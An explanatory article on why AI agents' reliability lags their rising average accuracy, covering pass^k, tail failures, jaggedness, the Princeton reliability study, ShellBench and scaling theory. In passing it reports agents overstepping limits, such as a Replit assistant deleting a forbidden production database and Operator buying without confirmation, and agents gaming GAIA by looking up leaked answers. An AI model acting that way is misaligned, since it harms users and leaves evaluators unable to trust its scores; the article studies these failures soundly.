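# Uneven skills and rare failures in AI systems whose average performance is rising

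## What an average score measures and what it leaves out

AI developers usually report progress as an average score, the share of a fixed set of test tasks that a system gets right. These averages have climbed every few months for several years. The systems still fail at particular tasks, on particular inputs, and on some repeats of tasks they have already solved, and someone who knows only the average can hardly predict where. Whether these failures decline as fast as the averages rise matters to anyone deciding how much work to give the systems, and the answer depends a good deal on what the average includes.

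### Models, agents, benchmarks and runs

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. Given a question, it continues with an answer. At each step it computes probabilities for the next fragment of text and usually picks one partly at random, so the same question can produce different answers. Some variation remains even with the randomness turned off, and *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists rounding in the arithmetic and server load among the causes. An agent is a language model that acts in several steps through tools such as a browser, a terminal or a database.

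A benchmark is a fixed collection of tasks with a rule for marking them. A simple example is HumanEval, introduced in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021). It has 164 short, handwritten programming problems, each with a few automatic tests, 7.7 on average, that a correct program must pass. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) covers a messier task, customer service for an imaginary shop or airline. The agent has a rulebook and a database, and a second language model plays the customer. In one retail task, the customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair. If the rules allow only the return or the exchanges, the customer will take whichever saves more money. The only correct change to the database is the return of the bottle. When the conversation ends, software compares the database with that correct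 final state, checks that the agent quoted the required sums, and gives a score of 1 or 0.

A run is one attempt at one task, which Anthropic's engineering guidance calls a "trial". Mean accuracy is the share of tasks a system gets right, averaged over runs. *Claw-Eval* (2026), a benchmark for agents, describes the calculation for N tasks with k runs each as averaging the k scores for each task and then averaging the N results. Every task therefore carries the same weight, regardless of how often it comes up in life or how serious a mistake on it would be.

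An average score also depends on how the test is graded and how much computing power is available. An earlier audit found errors in 24 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26. Yao and colleagues concede that an agent can earn full marks after issuing a return the customer never confirmed, which breaks the shop's rules. Anthropic describes the opposite case, in which a run failed the test as written because the agent had found the user a better solution. When Anthropic ran the coding benchmark Terminal-Bench 2.0 with different amounts of computing resources, scores differed by 6 percentage points between the set-ups with the least and the most resources.

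### Two agents with the same score

Suppose a benchmark has 100 tasks and perfect marking. Agent A always solves the same 90 tasks and always fails the other ten, while Agent B has a 90% chance of solving each task. Both average 90%, so the average score doesn't distinguish them.

Two common measures use repeated runs to distinguish systems with the same average score. pass^k, which Yao and colleagues introduced, is the chance that all k runs of a task succeed, averaged across tasks. pass@k, which Chen and colleagues made standard for programming, is the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds. Suppose system A always succeeds on 90 of 100 tasks and always fails the other ten, while system B has an independent 90% chance of success on every run of every task. Over eight runs, A scores 0.90 on both measures because its result on each task never changes. B scores about 0.43 on pass^8 (0.9^8)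 and 0.99999999 on pass@8 (1 − 0.1^8).

Agents A and B have the highest and lowest pass^k possible with a 90% average. If a task succeeds with probability p, then k successes in a row have probability p^k, which is never larger than p, so pass^k cannot exceed mean accuracy. Agent A's pass^k equals its mean accuracy. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) gives the lower bound: the average of p^k is at least the k-th power of the average of p. The two are equal when every task has the same p, as with agent B.

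Real agents fall in between. In 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4o succeeded in about 61% of runs on the retail half of τ-bench, but its pass^8, the chance of solving a task in all eight attempts, was about 25%. Pass^8 would have been 2% if the model had been equally likely to succeed on every task, and 61% if it had always solved the same tasks and always failed the rest. GPT-4o has long been superseded, but current models can also be inconsistent. In *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a test of multi-stage data analysis, GLM-5.3-Flash solved 26 of 48 tasks in one group at least once in three attempts, but only 15 all three times, so its result on the other 11 depended on the run. On another group, GPT-6-astra solved each task either in all three attempts or in none.

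A high enough average score guarantees high consistency, which supports the optimistic view. At 99% mean accuracy, pass^8 (the chance of succeeding on all eight runs of a task) cannot be lower than 0.92, and at 100% every run succeeds. Rabanser and colleagues accept this but reply that agents are still far from perfect on realistic tests and that evaluators keep writing harder ones.

Estimating either measure takes some care when there are few runs. If a task succeeds in three runs out of five, the runs form ten different pairs, of which three contain two successes and one contains two failures. The estimate is therefore 3/10 for pass^2 and 9/10 for pass@2. Squaring the observed 60% success rate would instead give 0.36 for pass^2, and Chen and colleagues show that the analogous shortcut for pass@k is biased. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) adds that earlier attempts must not affect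 later ones, which means resetting the database each time. When tasks are graded on a scale, the results also depend on the pass mark. In Claw-Eval, the ranking of models by pass^3 changed little when the pass mark moved slightly from 0.75, but changed much more at 0.90.

Some papers, including *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026), use "reliability" to mean success on every run. "Consistency" is the better word for that, because reliability also includes how well a system works when conditions change, whether its failures are predictable, and how much harm they do.

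### Who does the other ten tasks

Suppose two AI agents each average 90% on the same hundred daily tasks. Agent A always fails the same ten, so a firm can give those to an employee, leave the rest to A, and get all hundred right. Agent B fails a different ten or so each day, so the employee has to check all hundred results to find the errors.

A's advantage depends on someone knowing the list. Making it takes repeated runs, and someone can sort a new request only if it resembles the tested tasks closely enough. Tasks also can't always be separated. Coey (2026) points out in *On Jaggedness* that many jobs arrive as bundles, and that a bundle mixing tasks an AI does well with tasks it does badly yields much less than the same tasks assigned separately.

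Where results are easy to check, though, B is the better agent. Two runs give at least one correct result 99% of the time, and a test can identify it. A fails the same ten tasks again when it is rerun. Chen and colleagues found that their model Codex solved 28.8% of HumanEval in one attempt and 70.2% when it had a hundred attempts per problem and they used the tests to select a winner. Much of that gain depends on the tests. For a version of the model with further training, using the tests to choose gave a correct program for 77.5% of problems, while choosing the program the model had rated most probable gave one for only 44.5%.

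Coey's rule of thumb is that best-case performance matters when one success is enough, as with a mathematical proof, and worst-case performance matters when one failure can be catastrophic. But plenty of ordinary work allows only one attempt, even though failure wouldn't be catastrophic. Rabanser and colleagues imagine an airline's AI agent that receives the same refund request five times, approving it three times and refusing it twice. Each customer gets only one attempt, so two people with the same claim can get different answers.

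### Three kinds of tail

A tail failure is a failure that an average barely registers. The word covers three situations that call for different tests.

A benchmark may miss a failure because the input that triggers it is rare. If one customer in a thousand makes a certain kind of request, a benchmark of 100 tasks drawn at random from real traffic has roughly a 10% chance of including it. An agent that always fails on such requests could still score 100%. The mix of requests matters for common inputs too. A's 90% holds only while its ten bad tasks make up a tenth of the work. If they make up half, A drops to 50%, while B stays at 90% with any mix.

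The bad run may be a rare one on an ordinary task. B is an obvious case, since anyone who tries it a few dozen times will notice the problem. An agent that fails one run in a hundred is harder to catch, because five runs of a task will show no failure 95% of the time.

A severe outcome may also be rare. Agent C succeeds in 99% of runs on every task and deletes the customer's data in the other 1%.

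| Agent | Mean accuracy | pass^8 | pass@8 | What a failure does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 0.90 | 0.90 | leaves the task undone |
| B | 90% | 0.43 | almost 1 | leaves the task undone |
| C | 99% | 0.92 | almost 1 | deletes data |

Agent C beats A on every number in the table, including the one designed to measure consistency. Yet if a deletion is more than ten times as harmful as an undone task, C does more expected damage per run than B. If it is a thousand times as harmful, C does a hundred times as much expected damage as B. Scoring like τ-bench's doesn't capture this difference, because a wrong delivery address and an emptied database both get a 0. Rabanser and colleagues therefore leave safety violations, which they call a "tail phenomenon", out of their overall reliability score and report them separately. They cite a real incident similar to agent C's failure, in which a coding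 assistant from the company Replit deleted a production database after its user had forbidden such changes.

### Nines

Engineers count high success rates in nines. A system that works 90% of the time has one nine, 99% is two, 99.9% is three, and each further nine divides the failures by ten. Over 10,000 runs, going from two nines to three cuts failures from 100 to 10 but raises the average by only 0.9 of a percentage point. The next nine raises it by 0.09 of a point. Anthropic's 6-point difference between set-ups is large enough to hide either gain.

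Ordinary benchmarks are also too small to reliably distinguish an agent that succeeds on 99% of tasks from one that succeeds on 99.9%, even though the first fails ten times as often. On 100 tasks with one run each, the first gets a perfect score about 37% of the time and the second about 90% of the time. For comparison, Rabanser and colleagues cite the US aviation regulator's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours, or 99.9999999% reliability for each hour flown.

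Andrej Karpathy, who led self-driving work at Tesla from 2017 to 2022, told Dwarkesh Patel that building such systems is a "march of nines" in which every nine takes the same amount of work. A demonstration that works 90% of the time has reached the first nine, and Karpathy estimated that Tesla gained two or three nines over those five years. If that is right, each nine adds less to average accuracy than the one before, but still cuts the failure rate tenfold. This is one engineer's recollection of one industry, and Karpathy was unsure of the count.

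### Where "jagged" comes from

Agent A's pattern, strong on some tasks and hopeless on others, is now called "jagged". *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026), first released as a working paper in September 2023 by nine researchers including Ethan Mollick, drew on an experiment with management consultants. It described a "jagged technological frontier", meaning that AI can do some tasks but not others that look equally hard to people. On 25 July 2024, Karpathy posted about "Jagged Intelligence", noting that models could solve complex mathematical problems but got wrong whether 9.11 or 9.9 is larger. According to O'Toole (2026), in *Phrase*, Mollick replied within minutes with a link to the 2023 paper, and Karpathy answered that he might have come across it before.

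The observation that AI skills are uneven predates the term "jaggedness." *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) traces it to the roboticist Hans Moravec, who noted in 1988 that machines could excel at difficult reasoning and struggle with basic perception. The paper also makes the definition of jaggedness stricter. Because people's skills are uneven too, a model whose strengths and weaknesses match the human pattern counts as smooth, and only departures from that pattern count as jagged.

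### Four claims to test separately

Discussions of unreliable AI tend to run several claims together, and the evidence for one is often poor evidence for another.

One claim is that reliability improves more slowly than accuracy. Testing this requires measuring both across successive models, because a single model's low pass^8 (its average chance of succeeding on all eight attempts at a task) can't show a trend. The claim would be false if reliability and accuracy rose at the same rate.

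Uneven skills, or jaggedness, are differences in one system's performance across many tasks. Agent A is jagged but perfectly consistent, while Agent B is inconsistent but not jagged if people find the tasks equally hard. Morris and colleagues propose measuring jaggedness by scoring a model on each task in standard deviations from the human average and taking the spread of those scores. In their worked example, which uses only two tasks, the spread fell from 1.50 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.91 for Gemini 3 Pro, so jaggedness can shrink while the average rises.

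Brittleness is a large loss of performance after a change that should not matter to the task, such as a customer writing "end my plan" where the test had "cancel my subscription". We can't tell from the descriptions of A and B whether either is brittle. Someone has to test each again on the same task with different wording.

The remaining claim is that people who see a system do well in one area come to trust it in others. Someone who has watched A handle ninety tasks without an error may well give it the other ten. A benchmark that tests only the system can't show whether people do this, but how much harm A's unevenness causes depends on it.

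## Whether reliability has risen as fast as accuracy

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University measured accuracy and reliability on the same tasks for 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The oldest models date from early 2024 (GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Haiku) and the newest from 2026 (GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.5 Flash). They conclude that over 24 months accuracy improved greatly while reliability improved only slightly. Their data support this conclusion for consistency but suggest the opposite for rule-breaking. How far reliability lags overall depends on the unit of measurement.

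### Four dimensions and twelve metrics

The group took its framework from aviation, nuclear power, and other industries where failures can kill people. It divides reliability into consistency, robustness to changed conditions, predictability of failures, and safety, and measures these four dimensions with twelve metrics, each running from 0 to 1.

| Dimension | Metric | What the researchers compared |
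|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | successes and failures over five runs of a task |
| | Types of action | how often each kind of action occurred in each run |
| | Order of actions | the sequence of actions in each run |
| | Resources | cost, time and tool calls in each run |
| Robustness | Faults | accuracy with and without tool failures |
| | Environment | accuracy before and after changes in data formats |
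| | Prompt | accuracy with original and reworded instructions |
| Predictability | Calibration, discrimination, Brier score | the agent's stated confidence and its actual results |
| Safety | Compliance | the share of tasks with no broken rule |
| | Harm | how serious the broken rules were |

The researchers tested agents on GAIA's 165 questions, which require web browsing, work with files and several steps of reasoning, and on the 26 τ-bench airline tasks that remained after the earlier audit. Each GAIA question has a single answer that software can check. Each agent attempted every task five times. The researchers then had GPT-4o write five rewordings of each instruction, made tools fail with a probability of 20%, and changed the format of the data, for example from a departure time of 14:00:00 to 2:00 PM. Each robustness score is the accuracy under the change divided by the original accuracy,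 capped at 1. GPT-4o also read the records of the runs and graded any rule violations by severity.

The Brier score, which combines calibration with discrimination, makes up one third of the overall reliability score. Outcome consistency, which measures whether an agent gets the same result when it repeats a task, makes up only one ninth. Resource consistency, the average of the two action metrics, and each of the three kinds of robustness also make up one ninth each. The score excludes safety.

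Another group could reasonably have chosen differently. In *New Paper*, the blog post that announced the preprint, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan list this subjectivity as one of three reasons they might be wrong. They say they drew the dimensions from established engineering fields and fixed the list of metrics before running any experiments. Fixing the list in advance rules out picking metrics to fit the conclusion, but the weights still affect the trend. Tool failures and format changes make up two ninths of the score but have little effect on most agents. On GAIA, 13 of the 15 agents scored 0.97 or more for handling faults. A component already close to 1 can't rise much, so it slows the growth of the overall score even though the problem it measures is largely solved. Another two ninths concern an agent's route and its costs. Rabanser and colleagues accept that a varied route can be good,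 for example in brainstorming, and suggest that users drop the metrics that don't suit their purpose.

They also argue that the metrics would have given early warning of real failures. OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses a web browser, once made a purchase without the user's confirmation, which is the kind of violation a compliance test is meant to detect. A chatbot run by New York City gave businesses illegal advice, and tests of confidence and consistency might have exposed the problem. The argument is plausible, but the group matched the metrics to the incidents afterwards and did not test the systems before they failed.

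### Small gains on τ-bench, almost none on GAIA

Before the final version, the group audited its GAIA set-up and found three ways for an agent to reach the answers. A file containing the correct answer was in a folder the agent could open. File paths included the benchmark's name. Copies of the answers were also available online, and in many cases agents had looked them up directly. The researchers removed the answers and the name, blocked the common online copies, and installed a missing software component whose absence had made every task with an Excel file fail. The leaked answers may have inflated the earlier accuracy figures, since agents got credit for answers they had looked up.

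Reliability still improved less than accuracy after the repairs. According to Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, where the group publishes its results, every newly added model was noticeably more accurate than the ones before it. Reliability improved slightly on τ-bench, but on GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors.

According to Princeton's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5, the model was more accurate on τ-bench than on GAIA (79.5% against 62.8%) and more reliable (0.89 against 0.79). Rabanser and colleagues suggest that consistent behaviour is easier on τ-bench because the agent has a small set of tools and a closed database, while on GAIA it can go anywhere on the web. They also report that when instructions were reworded, most leading models lost little on τ-bench, but several dropped sharply on GAIA, where a slightly different reading of the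 question can start a different search. They add that the benchmarks' difficulty or the test procedure could also explain part of the gap.

With so few tasks, small changes are hard to interpret, because a single τ-bench task accounts for almost 4 percentage points of accuracy. Rabanser and colleagues also couldn't run every model at the same temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model chooses words. They set it to zero wherever they could, but reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, don't offer that setting and ran with their makers' defaults. That may make them look less consistent in comparison with older models that ran at zero. Even so, the researchers found reasoning models generally more reliable than the others, though their lead in reliability was smaller than their lead in accuracy.

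Larger models generally did better on calibration, robustness and safety, but smaller ones were often equally consistent or more so. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more from run to run because they have more ways to solve a problem. They found a related pattern across agents, which tended to choose the same types of action in each run but in a different order. However, part of the smaller models' advantage may come from how the consistency formula treats failure.

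### What the consistency formula measures

For a task with success rate p, outcome consistency is (2p − 1)². It equals 1 if every run succeeds or every run fails, and 0 if exactly half succeed. Over five runs, a task solved four times scores 0.36 and a task solved three times scores 0.04. An agent's score is the average of its task scores.

The preprint's formula for consistency contained an error. It divided an estimate of the variance between runs by the largest variance possible at that success rate. Whenever five runs gave mixed results, the ratio came to 1.25 and the score to −0.25, which the formula then raised to 0. A task solved four times out of five therefore scored as no more consistent than a coin toss. Four readers noticed the mistake independently. The outcome scores of 30% to 75% in the blog post come from the old formula. The final outcome scores, on Princeton's *Benchmark*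 page for GAIA, range from 58% to 84%.

This metric can't be independent of accuracy when accuracy is close to 100%, although Rabanser and colleagues describe their metrics that way. The formula gives 0 at p = 0.5, 0.64 at p = 0.9 and 0.96 at p = 0.99. These are also the lowest possible average scores at those levels of mean accuracy, for the same reason that pass^k has a lower bound, so the average score must approach 1 as mean accuracy approaches 100%.

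A second objection is that high enough accuracy would make reliability unimportant. If an agent fails only once in a hundred runs, people might tolerate the failures even if nobody can predict them. Rabanser and colleagues disagree when the stakes are high and no person checks the work. They think accuracy in those cases would have to reach between 99.9% and 99.999% before reliability stopped mattering, and they doubt that agents built on language models are on course for that. They offer this as a judgement and add that time will tell.

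Consistency is less closely tied to accuracy when accuracy is lower. Across the 15 agents on GAIA, the correlation between accuracy and outcome consistency is about 0.3. The correlation between accuracy and the overall reliability score is about 0.76, largely because the Brier score also tends to rise with accuracy. An agent that always states its average success rate as its confidence gets a Brier score of 0.75 at 50% accuracy and 0.91 at 90%. So the overall score doesn't separate reliability from accuracy as cleanly as the group's description suggests.

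The formula also scores steady failure as highly as steady success. The least accurate agent on GAIA got 12.9% of answers right and the most accurate got 79.2%, but both have an outcome consistency of 0.84. A small model that fails most tasks every time will look very consistent, and Rabanser and colleagues give this as the likely reason some models are more consistent on GAIA's harder questions. Repeated failure can't fully explain the small models' consistency, because weak agents can be steadier in other ways too. The actions and costs of one agent with 25.7% accuracy varied less than those of the most accurate agent.

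People who want work done will care more about whether an agent that has just solved a task would solve it again. Accuracy and outcome consistency are enough to estimate this. The chance that two runs of a task both succeed is the mean accuracy minus the average of p(1 − p), where p is the agent's chance of solving a given task. That average can be calculated from the consistency score, with a small correction for having only five runs. Dividing the result by accuracy gives the chance that a success repeats. On GAIA, this chance is 94% for the most accurate agent and 61% for the least accurate. The four agents with more than 65% accuracy all have a 93% or 94% chance, while the seven below 35% accuracy range from 60% to 78%.

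Measured by how often a success repeats, consistency does improve as accuracy rises, but individual models can fall behind. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 repeats about 80% of its successes, while a less accurate agent, which scores 54.7%, repeats 86%. GPT-5.5 does better on τ-bench, where it solves an average task 79.5% of the time and twice in a row about 74% of the time, so about 93% of its successes repeat. GPT-4o's 25% isn't a fair baseline for this, because it comes from retail tasks and covers eight attempts rather than two.

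### Faster in which unit

Whether reliability has risen as fast as accuracy depends on how improvement is measured. Suppose accuracy rises from 50% to 75% while reliability rises from 0.80 to 0.90. Accuracy has gained 25 points and reliability only 10, but the two have improved equally if measured by how much error remains. The share of wrong answers has halved, from 50% to 25%, and so has the shortfall in reliability, from 0.20 to 0.10.

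Log-odds are a common compromise. The log-odds of a success rate p is the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), which is 0 at 50%, 2.2 at 90% and 4.6 at 99%. Near the top of the scale, each additional nine, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, adds about 2.3, so log-odds show improvements that barely change the percentage. In the example, accuracy rises by 1.10 and reliability by 0.81.

The table below reworks the Princeton results in the same way, comparing the least accurate of the 15 agents with the most accurate. It uses Princeton's averages over both benchmarks. "Shortfall" means the distance from a perfect score.

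| Measure | Least accurate agent | Most accurate agent | Gain in points | Shortfall divided by | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 16.7% | 80.0% | 63 | 4.2 | 3.0 |
| Overall reliability | 0.69 | 0.85 | 16 | 2.1 | 0.9 |
| Outcome consistency | 0.80 | 0.85 | 5 | 1.3 | 0.3 |
| Compliance with rules | 0.67 | 0.99 | 32 | about 33 | 3.9 |

Accuracy has risen more than overall reliability in every unit, but the margin varies. Its gain in points is four times as large. The share of wrong answers has halved about twice, while the shortfall in reliability has halved once. Part of the difference in points arises because reliability started higher. An agent that gets five tasks in six wrong still scores 0.69 for reliability, so it can gain only 31 points.

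For compliance, the answer depends on the unit. Accuracy gained twice as many points as compliance, but rule-breaking fell by a larger factor, from a third of tasks to about one in a hundred. Because the published scores are rounded to two decimals, that factor could be anywhere from about 20 to 70, but even 20 is well above accuracy's 4.2. Rabanser and colleagues likewise report that recent models break markedly fewer rules, and that wrong charges and refunds are the most common remaining violations. The overall reliability score excludes safety, so this improvement doesn't appear in the headline trend.

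These comparisons are between weak and strong agents, which isn't quite the same as comparing old agents with new ones. A language model also judged which rules the agents broke, and there were so few tasks that the rarest and most serious violations may not have occurred.

Rabanser and colleagues' third reason they might be wrong is that reliability can improve more slowly than accuracy without improving slowly in absolute terms. A straight line through their preprint results would reach 100% reliability in three years. They don't believe this projection because they expect, as Karpathy does, that each further nine of reliability (going from 99% to 99.9%, for example) will be about as hard to gain as the one before. That expectation measures progress in ratios, but they report reliability's lag in percentage points. Anyone who accepts it should compare past trends in ratios too, which narrows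 the gap between reliability and accuracy but doesn't close it.

Slow progress in reliability does not have to slow adoption. Rabanser and colleagues point out that AI coding assistants came into wide use despite imperfect reliability because a person reviews the code before it takes effect. They think an agent that fails unpredictably on a tenth of its tasks may be a useful assistant but is unacceptable when it works alone.

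### Everyday work in ShellBench

None of the Princeton models still leads the field. *ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark released in November, tests newer ones. Its 100 everyday tasks draw on more than 10 million user requests. It tested 12 models with five harnesses, the software that connects a model to its tools and files, for a total of 53,100 runs.

In a typical task from *Introducing ShellBench, the benchmark for real-world tasks* (Koc, 2026), the agent gets a short request and a workspace of emails, spreadsheets, receipts and chat logs. The median workspace has 188 files. Most tasks include a complication, such as an outdated record, two similar-looking accounts or a malicious instruction. Software tests grade ten of the tasks. For the other 90, a judge checks the answer against a list of criteria, and the agent must meet every required one to pass.

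The best model, GPT-6 Astra, passed 62.5% of its attempts. It completed 75.1% of tasks at least once in three attempts and 48.8% all three times, so it had mixed results on about a quarter of the tasks. It would have completed only 24% of tasks all three times if it had been equally likely to succeed on every task, and 62.5% if it had always solved the same ones. The actual 48.8% is closer to the 62.5%. After one success, its chance of succeeding on another attempt at the same task works out at about 86%, between GPT-5.5's 80% on GAIA and 93% on τ-bench. The tasks differ too much for these figures to show a trend, but results still vary from run to run in a model a generation newer.

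Some of this inconsistency may come from the marking. Koc warns that the judge marked each run only once, so a change of verdict between runs might reflect the judge rather than the agent. Noise can be large in such benchmarks. An audit published with ClawBench, another test of agents, attributed 47.3% of the variance in run scores to chance differences between runs.

The pass rate also depends heavily on how strict the marking is. In a task about planning a group dinner, agents picked the right restaurant in 522 of 531 attempts, but only 152 attempts passed. Another 331 failed only because they didn't name the files that supported the group's budget or timing. Someone who just wanted a restaurant would count most of those as successes, but an accountant reconciling payments might well need the evidence. Rubio-Licht (2026) reports in *OpenClaw offers an agent reality check* that omitted information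 contributed to 51% of failures, and that in 87% of those cases the agent had already collected the information.

EconoTimes' *ShellBench Finds AI Agents Passed Tasks While Breaking Safety Rules* (2026) reports 2,589 safety failures among 26,151 runs that otherwise met the correctness requirements, or about one in ten. Some involved recommendations about simulated payments. Compliance was much lower than the 99% achieved by Princeton's most accurate agent, though ShellBench includes deliberate traps and Princeton's study left out deliberate attacks. Princeton's low violation rates may therefore not carry over to messier work.

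### Wrong answer keys and missing information

Some recorded failures come from errors in the benchmark, not from the agent. If the answer key is wrong for 5% of items, a perfect agent will appear to fail 5% of the time. These errors matter little while agents make many mistakes of their own, but they account for a larger share of recorded failures as agents improve. If an agent's true error rate falls from 2% to 0.2%, its recorded error rate on this benchmark falls only from about 6.9% to 5.2%, a drop of about a quarter instead of 90%.

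Because some benchmark questions had wrong labels, developers could dismiss the last few per cent of errors as noise, which hid real failures. In 2025 Joshua Vendrow and colleagues built what they called "platinum benchmarks" by removing wrong labels and ambiguous questions from items in fifteen popular benchmarks. When they tested leading models of that time on the cleaned items, the models still got some simple questions wrong, including arithmetic word problems for schoolchildren, so label noise explained only part of the remaining error.

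Rabanser and colleagues similarly compared all 50 τ-bench airline tasks with the 26 that survived the audit. Accuracy was significantly higher on the clean tasks, and predictability and safety were better for almost every agent, but consistency and robustness showed no reliable improvement. That makes sense, because an agent that always gives the right answer to a question with a wrong key is marked wrong every time, which counts as perfect consistency. Bad labels can make accuracy look stuck, but they can't easily explain why an agent passes a task on one attempt and fails it on the next, though an inconsistent judge or an ambiguous task can.

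Ambiguity in the input also limits how reliable any model can be. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (Majumdar, 2026) defines a "reliability ceiling" as I(X;Y)/H(Y), where X is the input and Y the desired output. H(Y) is the uncertainty about the output before seeing the input, and I(X;Y) is how much of that uncertainty the input removes. If the ratio is below 1, the input doesn't fully determine the right output, and a bigger model can't remove the remaining uncertainty.

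Majumdar divides the gap into two parts. The first comes from information that exists but is missing from the input, such as a company's refund policy, and giving the model the document closes this part. The second comes from questions with no settled answer, such as which of two poems is better. Majumdar illustrates this with benchmarks on which the top models' scores have bunched together, close to perfect in mathematics but mostly well below that in writing. The ceiling concerns information, so it isn't a maximum pass rate for GAIA or ShellBench. It does suggest that some failures in everyday work call for a better request or another file, and that a better model won't remove them.

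### Problems on which larger models do worse

An average can also rise while results on particular problems get worse. Hakim (2026), in *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models*, looked for such cases by testing 31 models on 1,485 problems from five standard benchmarks in mathematics, science, reading and common sense. The models ranged from 0.5 billion to 405 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. The larger models did better than the smaller ones on 715 problems, as expected, but did worse on 115 (7.7%), by an average of 28.4 percentage points.

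Hakim suspected that the larger models were making mistakes because they wrote too much, and tested this by giving the 115 problems to three small and four large models with different instructions. With ordinary prompts, the small models got 84.4% right and the large ones 40.2%. When the prompts limited answers to under 50 words for mathematics and under 10 for reading comprehension, the large models gained 26.3 points and the small ones lost 3.1. The gap shrank by two thirds, from 44.2 points to 14.8. On the problems from the school mathematics and scientific knowledge benchmarks, the large models overtook the small ones. In reading comprehension, where a question can require connecting several sentences of a passage, shorter answers didn't help and the gap grew slightly.

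Asking for only the answer narrowed the gap further, to 7.8 points, but both groups were less accurate than with short answers, so some written reasoning helped. Much of the large models' loss came from how they answered, and changing the prompt recovered it, so they could evidently solve many of the problems they had been failing.

The 7.7% figure warrants some caution because Hakim chose the problems by their results. Among 1,485 problems, some will favour the smaller models by luck, and large models will tend to do better under any new prompt on problems chosen because they did badly. Luck probably doesn't account for everything, because the same effect should have lowered the small models' scores on problems chosen because they did well, and they lost only 3 points. Testing the short prompts on randomly chosen problems would have shown how much was luck.

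The models were also older open ones, several generations behind those in ShellBench, and they answered questions without tools, so the experiment can't show how often today's leading models fail problems that smaller ones solve. It does show that average accuracy can rise while performance on some problems gets worse, which developers will find only if they compare models problem by problem.

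## Why training leaves skills uneven and rare cases until last

Developers train a language model in two main stages, and each can leave gaps. During pretraining, the model learns to predict text well on average, so rare cases count for little. During reinforcement learning, it practises tasks and receives a reward for good results. Developers favour tasks that software can mark, so the model gets less practice at other kinds of work.

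### How an average favours frequent cases

In pretraining, the model's loss on each token, or fragment of text, is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to that token before seeing it. In base 2, a probability of 1 gives a loss of 0 bits, 1/2 gives 1 bit and 1/1,024 gives 10 bits. The training program averages the loss over a large batch of tokens, calculates a small change to each parameter that would lower that average, makes the changes and moves on to the next batch.

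Every token has the same weight in the average loss, so a pattern's influence on the parameters depends on how often it appears. Suppose learning either of two patterns would reduce the loss by 2 bits each time that pattern appears. Learning one that appears in one token in a hundred lowers the average loss by 0.02 bits, while learning one that appears in one token in a million lowers it by 0.000002 bits, ten thousand times less. When the two compete for the same parameters, training favors the common one. Even when they don't compete, the model gets far fewer examples of the rare one to learn from.

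Training leaves rare cases until last regardless of their difficulty or stakes. An easy pattern can be rare, and a badly mispredicted drug dose adds no more to the loss than an equally mispredicted film title.

### Skills in order of use

As models grow, their average loss falls smoothly along a power law, so each tenfold increase in size shrinks the reducible part of the loss by about the same factor. But particular abilities often appear suddenly. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed one explanation for both in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*. They suppose that a model's knowledge consists of separate pieces, or "quanta", each a fact, an algorithm or some other basic skill that the model either has or lacks. They also suppose that some skills are needed more often than others, with frequency falling off as a power law, and that a well-trained model learns the most frequently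 needed skills first.

In symbols, the k-th most used skill matters for a share p_k = k^−(α+1) / ζ(α+1) of predictions. The exponent α sets how steeply use declines, and ζ(α+1) is the sum that makes all the shares add up to 1. If a prediction costs a bits when the model has the skill and b bits when it doesn't, a model with the n most used skills has an average loss of about

L = a + (b − a) · n^−α / (α · ζ(α+1)).

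The first term is a floor. The second adds up how often each skill the model still lacks is needed, then multiplies that total by the extra penalty for lacking a skill.

Either model size or training data can limit n. If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, a model ten times as large has room for ten times as many skills. If a model needs τ examples to learn any skill, then D training examples let it learn skills up to the one for which D · p_n = τ. That makes n proportional to D^(1/(α+1)), so each additional example adds fewer new skills.

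### A worked example with 1,000 skills

In a simplified example, there are 1,000 skills, and the kth most common is used in proportion to 1/k², which corresponds to α = 1. Each request needs exactly one skill, the model succeeds only if it has that skill, and learning a skill takes 1,000 examples.

| Skills learned | Share of all skills | Share of requests that succeed | Training examples needed |
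|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 94.3% | 164,000 |
| 100 | 10% | 99.5% | 16.4 million |
| 1,000 | 100% | 100% | 1.64 billion |

Going from 10 learned skills to 100 cuts failures to about a tenth and takes a hundred times as much data. At that point 900 skills are still unlearned, but only about one request in 184 needs any of them. Learning all 900 would take another hundredfold increase in data and add half a percentage point to average performance.

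Someone whose work needs only skills from the bottom 900 would see the model fail every time, before and after the improvement from 94.3% to 99.5%. A tester who weighted every skill equally would report a score of 10% for the model that scores 99.5% on real traffic.

How much such gaps lower the average depends on how steeply use declines. Michaud and colleagues measured a scaling exponent of 0.083 across six models from Pythia, a family of open models by the research group EleutherAI. In their theory α has the same value, so use would fall in proportion to k^−1.083, much more gently than 1/k². With 1,000 skills, the top 10 would then cover only about 47% of use and the top 100 about 76%, so missing many of the rarer skills would noticeably lower the average. But the exponent describes tokens of general text, and the requests that reach a particular product may be far more concentrated. A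 shop's customer-service agent, for example, probably gets a few kinds of request most of the time.

### How well the theory fits

To check that networks can learn in this way, Michaud and colleagues built an artificial problem with 500 subtasks. Each input specified one subtask and supplied 100 random bits, and the network had to predict whether three particular bits contained an odd or an even number of ones. The subtasks differed only in which three bits mattered and in how often they appeared, so none was harder than another. As the networks or training sets grew, the average loss fell smoothly. On any single subtask, the loss stayed flat and then dropped abruptly, and the networks learned the subtasks roughly in order of frequency.

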